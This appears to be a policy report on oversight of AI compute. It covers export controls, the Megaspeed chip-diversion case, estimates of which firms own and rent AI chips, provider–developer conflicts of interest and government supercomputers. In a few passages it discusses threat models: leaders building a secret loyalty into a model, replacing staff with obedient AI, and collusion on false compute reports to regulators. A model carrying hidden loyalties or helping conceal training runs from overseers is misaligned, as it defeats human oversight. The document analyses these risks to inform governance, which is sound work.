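In the best-known current case, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of routing Nvidia chips to China. A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

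Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer became involved. Most of that account comes from unnamed officials, as Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) points out. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges, and no one had proved that Megaspeed broke the law.

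Even on the official timeline, enforcement was slow. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records the year after they opened the case, and they needed another government's help to inspect Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list only after the request for records. The end-use rules depend on what the seller knows, but a manufacturer selling through intermediaries may honestly not know where its chips end up.

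The two departments also reported that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. They presented this as a strong record, but it is also evidence that smuggling is a large business. The number of charges cannot show what share of it investigators have caught.

The November rule relies partly on foreign governments to do more to prevent evasion. BIS warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It could also place foreign companies on the Entity List. These measures could make a host government more willing to inspect data centres, but they could also harm operators there who have done nothing wrong.

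### Buyers that the controls do not cover

Diversion is a failure to enforce the controls, and governments could reduce it with more inspectors, better records or a registry of chips. These measures would not help screen buyers who do not need a licence.

American companies that build data centres at home are the largest group that chip export controls leave out. When one of them buys chips from an American supplier and installs them in the United States, nothing is exported, so BIS has no licence to decide on, however large the purchase. By Epoch AI's median estimates, each of the five American developers it compared has roughly 800 to 2,200 times the amount of compute that triggers a licence requirement when a foreign data centre provides it to Chinese companies. Whatever share of their compute is in the United States, the export rules do not require these developers to tell the government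 what they are training or whose instructions their models follow.

An American data centre can probably also rent chips to a Chinese company without a licence under the November rule. BIS applies the new requirement to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and says it is aimed at overseas data centres. A data centre in Virginia that bought its chips in the United States has not exported, re-exported or transferred them abroad. The stalled 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have required that data centre to check the Chinese company.

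Owners in most allied countries are also largely free of these checks. A French company can buy chips, train models for its own use and change its plans freely. The provision on later changes of use would affect it only if it began serving companies from China or another listed country. Much the same would be true of an allied government. Developers that use Chinese-made chips depend less on American suppliers.

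BIS designed the controls to preserve the United States' lead over its rivals, and the January rule explicitly aims to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. Forethought's argument about coups gives a reason to worry if the controls work. They would leave a larger share of the world's advanced compute with American companies and the American government, and they do not check how either uses it at home.

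## Developers that own their data centres

Export controls don't cover American companies that install chips in the United States, and a few of those companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

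These figures include many chips that the owners rent out, so they do not show how much AI development customer checks miss. Oracle mainly serves outside customers, while Meta had no cloud business in 2025. The amount missed depends on how much compute goes to developers in the same company or group as the owner.

### Counting owners and users

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate who owns them. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, mostly from their revenue, and divides them among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports. It gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, repeats the calculation with many combinations drawn from those ranges, and reports the median and the interval containing the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share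 at about two-thirds instead of 71%, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

Epoch AI counts a company as the owner if it controls the chips, even where outside investors hold part of the legal title. It also counts chips soon after their makers deliver them, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

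A second set of estimates covers the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
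| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI, which SpaceX has since bought. Together with Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, it accounts for about half of the total:

(1,583,000 + 996,000 + 615,000) ÷ 6,127,000 ≈ 52%

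OpenAI and Anthropic used the other 2.9 million and rented nearly all of it.

The 52% includes some chips that did not belong to the parent companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Meta was renting about 91,000 H100-equivalents, and that SpaceXAI had about 61,000 at smaller sites and from cloud companies. Excluding these chips, the self-supplied share is just under 50%. The documentation also puts SpaceXAI's total at 635,000, slightly above the figure in the published table, but this barely changes the share.

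Adding medians is only an approximation, but the uncertainty about Google and Meta matters much more. With the other three companies at their medians, the self-supplied share would be 43% if Google and Meta were both at the bottom of their intervals and 62% if both were at the top. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) makes clear that the estimates also leave out Chinese developers, so "about half" describes only these five companies.

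### Why the self-supplied figures are less certain

Google DeepMind and Meta have the widest intervals in the table relative to their medians, largely because outsiders cannot see how a parent company divides its chips.

OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this figure to estimate the number of chips, then checked the result against an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

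DeepMind has no comparable bill. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimates that 69% of them were running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, Google's own model, so Epoch AI assigns about 35% of it to DeepMind, along with 57% of the other half:

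3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The published median is slightly higher because the model samples from whole ranges instead of multiplying their midpoints. Epoch AI says the 35% and 57% involve "significant guesswork". Alphabet, Google's parent, reports spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on activities that are mainly shared AI research, but that figure combines computing with salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

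About 1.72 million of Meta's H100-equivalents were running, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory had roughly half of them. Most of the rest probably ran recommender systems for Meta's social networks.

SpaceXAI also owns its compute through its parent, yet its compute estimate has the narrowest interval of the five. Nearly all of its chips were in two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Both served only that developer, and SpaceX has described them in public filings. A developer's compute is therefore hardest to measure when it is part of a large fleet with many other uses.

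### Changes during 2026

The December 2025 figures are already well out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), have contributed to that growth. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. That is about 40% of the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, although some of the chips went to other companies.

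SpaceX now rents out some of the compute it owns. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October. Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI. A customer check could apply to Anthropic's lease but would not cover SpaceX's own developers.

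The developers that rent have also grown quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its cloud bill for the whole of 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion. The share of compute that the five developers supply themselves may therefore have fallen below half during 2026.

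That decline may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to run their own data centres. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that the two would become "no different from a hyperscaler". Tan sells them chips and so has an interest in this forecast, but work has begun. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, have closed an initial $35 billion in financing for one gigawatt of computing for Anthropic. The partners plan to support more than 20 gigawatts for the two developers by the end of 2028. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. If these plans go ahead, customer checks will cover less of the two companies' computing each year, even if the rules stay the same.

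### How a team inside the company gets chips

Suppose a team at Google DeepMind wants to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, or about 14,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. A start-up that wanted as many chips would have to rent them from a cloud company, where Egan and Heim's checks would begin.

The DeepMind team would instead ask a manager, who would weigh the request against the needs of other research teams, search, advertising and the cloud business, and then assign the chips or refuse. Google would probably keep a record of the request and the run for its own planning, and it might be as detailed as a cloud company's records on a customer. But no second company is involved, so nobody has a duty to ask what the team is doing or to report it.

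Company managers can also move chips from one use to another. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google was using about 740,000 H100-equivalents internally for work outside DeepMind, and Meta was using about 830,000 outside its AI laboratory. Together that is nearly 1.6 million, about as many as DeepMind was using. Moving them to AI development would be expensive, since recommender systems earn both companies a lot of money, and some of the chips may not be in clusters large enough for frontier training. Even so, Google and Meta could do it without signing a new contract or buying more chips.

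Promises to outside customers limit this freedom. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in July 2026 that Google had hurt its own model development by agreeing to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs without keeping the right to take them back. The Taiwanese news service 台灣產經新聞網 reported this in *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, Anthropic had a firmer claim on those chips than Google's own researchers did. A contract gives the customer rights and a regulator something to inspect, but DeepMind has no such contract and so doesn't face that scrutiny.

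Some developers both own and rent compute. In 2025 Meta signed large deals to rent chips from CoreWeave, Google and Nebius, and reportedly from Oracle. Those companies could check Meta as a customer and measure how much of their compute it uses. But Meta decides which jobs run on rented chips, so it could use its own data centres for any work it wanted to hide.

### The legal meaning of "customer"

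The wording of the rules also leaves out developers that own their data centres. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, a 2024 proposal that has since stalled, defines a customer as a person or organisation that contracts with a provider of infrastructure. In the definition that the National Law Review quotes, the service must be "offered to a consumer". The Bureau of Industry and Security describes such services as running on servers "offered for rent or lease", and its identity checks apply when a foreign person opens or keeps an account.

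DeepMind's training run would not meet this definition if Google just assigned DeepMind the chips, because Google would not be offering them to a consumer and there would be no contract. The absence of a price would not matter, since the proposal counts free trials as a service.

Whether the developer counts as a customer is less clear if it is a separate company within the group. A subsidiary might sign an agreement to use its parent's chips, and a foreign subsidiary might then count as a foreign customer. The parent would be verifying the identity of a company it already owns, so it would learn nothing, and the government would learn only what the parent chose to pass on.

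Commerce based its definition on contracts and accounts because it was trying to catch foreign hackers who rent American servers. That definition is poorly suited to the problem of a well-known company training a dangerous model on its own machines.

Heim and colleagues write of "compute providers" instead of "cloud" companies because "cloud" describes a way of doing business, and they wanted to include firms such as Meta that supply compute mainly to themselves. A company could not escape their proposed duties by labelling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to name itself as a customer. The duties would depend on the amount of compute and the kind of work, whether or not anyone had rented the chips.

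This definition would close the legal gap, but the company would still be checking its own statements. Securing and record keeping, two of the four roles that Heim and colleagues give to providers, could work fairly well inside one company, because the owner wants to protect its models and needs to know which teams are using its chips. Enforcement is the least likely to work, because a developer would have to stop its own project, whereas a cloud company that cuts off a customer loses some revenue.

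The regulator also can no longer supervise only a short list of suppliers, because it must deal with each self-supplied developer separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the data providers collect does not extend to "on-premises compute", meaning chips that an organisation runs for itself. An owner could take the same measurements on its own machines, but a government would have to require this and would then need a reason to believe the results.

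### Chips designed in-house

Most hyperscalers buy the majority of their AI compute from Nvidia, which knows how many chips it has sold them and could refuse to sell more. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which made up about three-quarters of the compute it owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that Amazon also designs AI chips on a large scale, while Meta's and Microsoft's programmes produce far fewer.

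A company that designs its own chips decides who gets them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation, but Google has no such seller between itself and its TPUs. Google orders the chips, installs them, and divides them between its own teams and outside customers.

Google can link enough of its own chips for frontier training. Jon Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that up to 9,216 of the seventh-generation TPUs, called Ironwood, can work together. A group that size has about the computing power of 21,000 H100s, so at 40% of its peak speed it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four and a half months. Peddie also estimates that an Ironwood server's total cost is 44% lower than a comparable Nvidia server's, which gives other large developers a reason to follow Google.

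Google still depends on other companies to make its chips. Broadcom helps design Ironwood, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces it. Amazon gets help with its Trainium chips from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. A developer that designs its own chips therefore relies on contractors who build to order instead of a seller of finished chips. The contractors could refuse future orders, but the chips already in Google's data centres would keep running.

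There are also few contractors. Broadcom ships TPUs for Google and Anthropic, and in 2026 it began shipping Jalapeno, the first chip designed for OpenAI. Broadcom can therefore see the orders of three of the five developers in Epoch AI's table. A government could learn a good deal from Broadcom's order book about how many custom chips American developers are acquiring.

### What outsiders can see

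A company with its own data centres cannot act entirely unseen, because building at this scale leaves evidence with many other companies. Epoch AI's estimates depend on that evidence.

Chip suppliers have the best information on quantities. They know the model, number and delivery date of the chips they sell, and can sometimes identify the user behind their direct customer. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Suppliers know much less about what happens after delivery. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that he often wonders whether customers will even install the company's chips on time, and a supplier that is unsure whether its chips are running cannot tell a regulator what they are computing.

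Lenders and investors have information on a developer's buildings and finances. Epoch AI notes that outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centres and will partly own Hyperion, which Meta is developing. Chips can also serve as security for a loan. A lender would want to know whether the chips exist, where they are, and whether the borrower's income will cover the repayments. It would have little financial reason to ask whose instructions a model follows. A company that pays for its chips out of profits may have no lender.

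Shareholders in listed companies get some of the same information. SpaceX disclosed that Colossus 1 and 2 provided about one gigawatt of compute, and that annual depreciation on its chips had risen by almost $1.7 billion in 2025. Such filings appear months after the event and describe whole campuses, so they would show that SpaceX had built a very large computer but not which training runs it had carried out.

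Power companies know how much electricity a site draws. Like satellite images of the buildings, this gives a rough idea of how many chips could be running there. But power companies cannot tell from the total electricity use whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to select advertisements.

All of these outsiders would probably struggle to spot a single project, because it is small compared with everything else the owner is doing. The 32,000 H100s in the earlier example are about 2% of DeepMind's estimated compute and less than 1% of Google's running fleet. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wide enough to fit 48 such projects at once. Outsiders would very likely notice if Google doubled its fleet, but probably not if it gave one team 14,000 TPUs for three months.

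Employees know much more about how the compute is used. Those who assign the chips know which team asked for them, how many it got and for how long, and the researchers know what they are training. Such information does get out. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a leaked OpenAI memo about its rival's capacity, and the press has reported on arguments inside Google over how to share out its compute. But someone has to decide to take the risk of leaking, and a company can limit how many people know about a sensitive project. Even the researchers on it might not notice a secret loyalty that a colleague had built into the model. If a chief executive replaced most of them with obedient AI systems, as Forethought fears, few people would know enough to report anything.

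## Developers that rent from investors and partners

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a separate company could check them as Egan and Heim proposed, but the check would establish very little. If a provider asked OpenAI for its directors, its owners and its reason for wanting chips, the answers would already be in the press. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's compute providers, would be among the largest shareholders listed. Neither developer would match a risk profile meant to catch shell companies and foreign buyers.

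Forethought worries about what a developer's leaders intend, which an identity check would not reveal. A chief executive building a hidden loyalty into a model could truthfully say the compute was for "training a language model".

A provider can still measure how much compute a customer uses and cut the customer off. How willing it is to act depends partly on how much it would lose, and the providers that supply OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a lot.

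### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its main contracts. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The stakes carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through one special share.

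Anthropic must also spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Another $44.9 billion for Microsoft brings the total to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the providers deliver it. A provider that cut Anthropic off would therefore probably lose the remaining payments.

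The three cloud companies also sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and keep a fee. Lichtenberg puts such sales at about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic also depends heavily on its suppliers. Its compute and infrastructure costs equalled 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

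Amazon's shares in Anthropic may matter more to it than the rent Anthropic pays. Their contract is worth at least $11 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, while a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the value of Amazon's stake by about $16 billion. A report that led a regulator to halt an important training run might well cause such a fall.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

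### OpenAI's suppliers and shareholders

The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, gives Microsoft 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, 26%. These percentages may predate OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), a February announcement of $110 billion in new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If they do, and Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake would have shrunk to about:

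27% × 730 ÷ (730 + 110) ≈ 23.5%

Amazon's part of the new investment was $50 billion, which would buy about 6% of OpenAI at that price. Amazon would then have a stake in both developers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, agreed to put in $30 billion.

OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. Tunguz, a venture investor, estimated in mid-2026 that OpenAI accounted for nearly half of Microsoft's $678 billion backlog of signed contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic together make up about half of the backlog announced by Amazon's cloud business, according to press reports quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Oracle's fortunes are also tied to OpenAI (Advisor Perspectives, February 2026). A provider can therefore have a strong reason to protect a customer even without owning part of it.

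OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. When the two companies changed their agreement in April 2026, Microsoft said these payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which by Epoch AI's high estimate uses about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have no control over those chips. Microsoft is then both the provider and the company running the model, so a check on OpenAI's account would miss this compute.

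### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), with many passages blacked out to protect trade secrets.

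The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received from investors on those investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Some investors also had the right to advise the developer or to hear about important decisions in advance. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud.

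Investors also learned things that an ordinary cloud company would not. One provider saw its partner's revenue figures every week. Engineers from one company could spend most of their time working with the other, and one company described these engineers as the main way to transfer technology.

This suggests that a compute provider that has invested in a developer could be better informed when checking it than a provider with no stake. An engineer working alongside the developer's researchers might notice something odd about a training run that chip counts would not show. But the engineer's employer would also be among the companies that a report to the government would hurt most.

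FTC staff were studying competition, so they did not examine whether a provider would report its partner to a safety regulator. They also did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners supported the report only in part, as the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) records. Ferguson became the agency's chair days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance under the new administration uncertain.

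### The incentive to make false reports

Heim and colleagues argue that developers and providers with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. Suppose a developer must report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a report could lead to months of safety testing. The developer passes the threshold but tells the regulator that it trained several smaller models. The provider could use its records to expose the lie, but that would delay a product that also earns the provider money.

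The provider could accept the developer's explanation in a doubtful case and not investigate. Such leniency is probably more likely than the two companies agreeing on a false story, and it would be much harder to prove.

Providers have reasons to be honest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other large businesses that a scandal could damage. They also sell their own AI models, so they might not mind if a regulator slowed a competitor. US law has not yet required providers to report American developers' training runs, so there is no record of what they would do.

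Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny and reporting wherever the provider and developer are closely linked. Public company filings are a poor substitute for this scrutiny. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business ties, only four of which both sides named. The cloud company Akamai reported a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai. Such omissions can be legal, but because of them an inspector would need to see the contracts.

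Heim and colleagues also suggest a whistleblower scheme. It might work better for rented compute than for a company's own data centres, because people at two companies would know about a large job. The provider's technicians could report that a customer had used far more chips than it declared, though they would rarely know what the model was for.

In the longer term, Heim and colleagues want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Governments could make compliance a condition of a provider's operating licence or its access to advanced chips. They could also use competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, but it kept its financial interest. Removing that interest would mean making providers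 sell their stakes, a far more drastic step.

### How banks and auditors handle the same conflict

Banking law has long restricted loans to borrowers that a bank has reason to favour. In the United States, these include the bank's affiliates, which are usually companies that control the bank or have the same owner. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain other dealings, may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital, and the limit for all affiliates combined is 20%. The bank must deal with affiliates on market terms, and separate rules bar it from giving its own directors and executives unusually favourable loans. The board must approve larger loans to these insiders, and the borrower may not take part in the vote.

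The comparison holds for the basic conflict of interest, because the company judging the customer benefits from a favourable answer. Some of the remedies would also apply. A provider could have staff with no responsibility for the partnership decide whether to report a developer. A rule requiring market terms would also be relevant, because FTC staff found that some developers received much larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones. The staff could not, however, compare these discounts with other privately negotiated prices.

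The lending limits are less useful. They protect a bank from losing too much money on one group of borrowers, but a provider can file a false report about a customer of any size. A bank also loses its own money on a bad loan, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the provider. Banking law mainly tests for control, often based on ownership of 25% of a class of voting shares. Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic would not meet that test, so a rule for compute providers would have to count every kind of financial interest.

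The rules for auditors are stricter. An American accounting firm may not own any shares in a public company whose accounts it audits. Congress added restrictions in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The new law banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years. It also created a board to inspect audit firms.

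By this standard, Amazon and Google could not act as independent checkers of Anthropic. Even a provider that owned no shares in its customer would fail the standard, because its main business with the customer is selling compute. A developer cannot change data centres every five years as easily as an audit firm can change partners. FTC staff noted that contracts and technical barriers in these partnerships can make switching harder. A more practical arrangement would be for the provider to keep the records of compute use and for an outside auditor with no financial interest in either company to certify them.

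### Why renting may still be safer than owning

Despite these conflicts, renting leaves someone outside the developer with the power to stop its work. Heim and colleagues point out that there are no rules on when a provider must use that power. If an employee told the government that Anthropic's leaders were building a secret loyalty into a model, officials could, if the law allowed, order Amazon and Google to halt the work. If a developer ran its own data centres, officials would have to send the order to the leaders under suspicion.

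A provider that serves several rival developers may also find it easier to cut one off. Microsoft and Amazon both have contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so either could offer one developer's chips to the other. FTC staff quoted internal documents in which one provider noted that it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. While demand for chips is high, cutting off a developer might therefore cost a provider less than the size of the contract suggests. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers might put their own needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested.

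Using several providers makes a cover-up harder, because more companies would have to keep quiet. But it also divides the evidence, because each provider can measure only the compute it supplies. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*), so it can move at least some jobs between providers.

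Ordinary contract rights may be too slow for an emergency. The investment firm InterCapital describes an agreement, apparently Anthropic's original one with SpaceX, that either side could end with 90 days' notice. In that time, a developer with 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. To stop a dangerous run, a government would need the power to order an immediate suspension.

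### Plans for chips of their own

Anthropic has begun to obtain chips without going through a cloud company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary gets equipment directly from Broadcom. Broadcom will accept interest-bearing notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for up to $42 billion of the fees. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom total $161.2 billion, more than half as much as its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies.

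Broadcom could presumably recover the leased equipment if Anthropic stopped paying, but a leasing company that does not operate the machines cannot monitor their daily use or halt a job. Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD and TSMC also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. A government checking Anthropic's reports against its suppliers' sales records would be relying on companies with a financial interest in Anthropic.

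OpenAI is moving the same way, with a chip of its own design from Broadcom and plans to buy Google's TPUs. Some arrangements fall between renting and owning. Most of Oracle's $638 billion backlog in June 2026 came from large AI contracts in which customers had paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Oracle still runs the data centres and could switch the machines off. But it could not simply rent customer-owned chips to someone else, and the customer might eventually move them to its own building.

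## Governments that own or command compute

A government can order a cloud company to cut off a dangerous customer. If the government itself is using the compute, someone else would have to stop it, and who could do so depends on how the government gets its compute. It may own the machines, direct a national company that owns them, or buy computing as a secure cloud service. It may also host "sovereign" data centres that foreign firms run.

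### How much compute governments own

Ownership of the largest supercomputers suited to AI has shifted from governments and universities to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to cover about 500 systems, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the systems' total performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and the remainder had mixed ownership or funding.

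In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with the computing power of about 3,500 H100s. Oak Ridge still led in mid-2023 with Frontier, which was equal to about 14,600 H100s. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of industry's leading systems grew 2.7-fold.

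The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it covers governments better than companies, because governments publish more about their machines, so the true public share may be below 15%. But the dataset would omit secret military and intelligence systems, and a government can also use machines it does not own.

Epoch AI gives a separate 15% figure for the approximate share of Nvidia's 2025 AI sales that went to "sovereign AI". Nvidia uses this term for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Companies seem to own most of these projects, so the figure reflects governments' interest in compute but is weak evidence of how much they own.

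### Machines that belong to the state

The US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has some of the largest known government-owned supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40% of its peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 65 days, but the department would have to interrupt the computer's main work, simulating nuclear weapons.

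The Department of Energy's planned machines are much larger. Argonne National Laboratory has announced Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, which will have 10,000 and is expected in 2026. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would have the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks. That is still about 40% of the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison, was using in December 2025. Two more machines, Mission and Vision, will go to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

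Europe's largest public system, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. The European Union and the German authorities paid for it. In China, the state-owned Sunway OceanLight had the computing power of about 6,000 H100s in 2021, and Pilz and colleagues rank it first in the world for that year. China has not entered it in the Top500, the usual public ranking of supercomputers.

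The people who run such a machine are best placed to refuse an improper job. Contractors manage most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the directors of those laboratories are not federal officials and might object. But the department can replace the contractor, and an employee who tells a journalist about classified work may go to prison. The manufacturers could withhold spare parts and software updates, but that would degrade the machine over months and would not stop a training run already under way.

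Outside investors may get some say. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities to help it build a centre on the scale of 100,000 chips, possibly the same project as Solstice. According to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026), the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. The laboratory also wanted to hear from organisations that might reserve capacity there (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). A company that had reserved part of the machine would notice if the government took that part away, but it would probably know little about what the government was running on the rest.

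### National companies under state direction

China's government owns the country's three big telecommunications companies, which also run data centres. One of them, China Mobile, opened a centre in Hohhot in 2024 with a reported speed of 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, equivalent to about 6,700 H100s. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also have large fleets of chips. Epoch AI's total for China covers chips sold to Chinese companies, and Epoch AI notes that this does not mean the government owns them.

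Ownership of compute matters less in China than elsewhere, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese cloud company could identify a security ministry as its customer and still have no safe way to refuse it.

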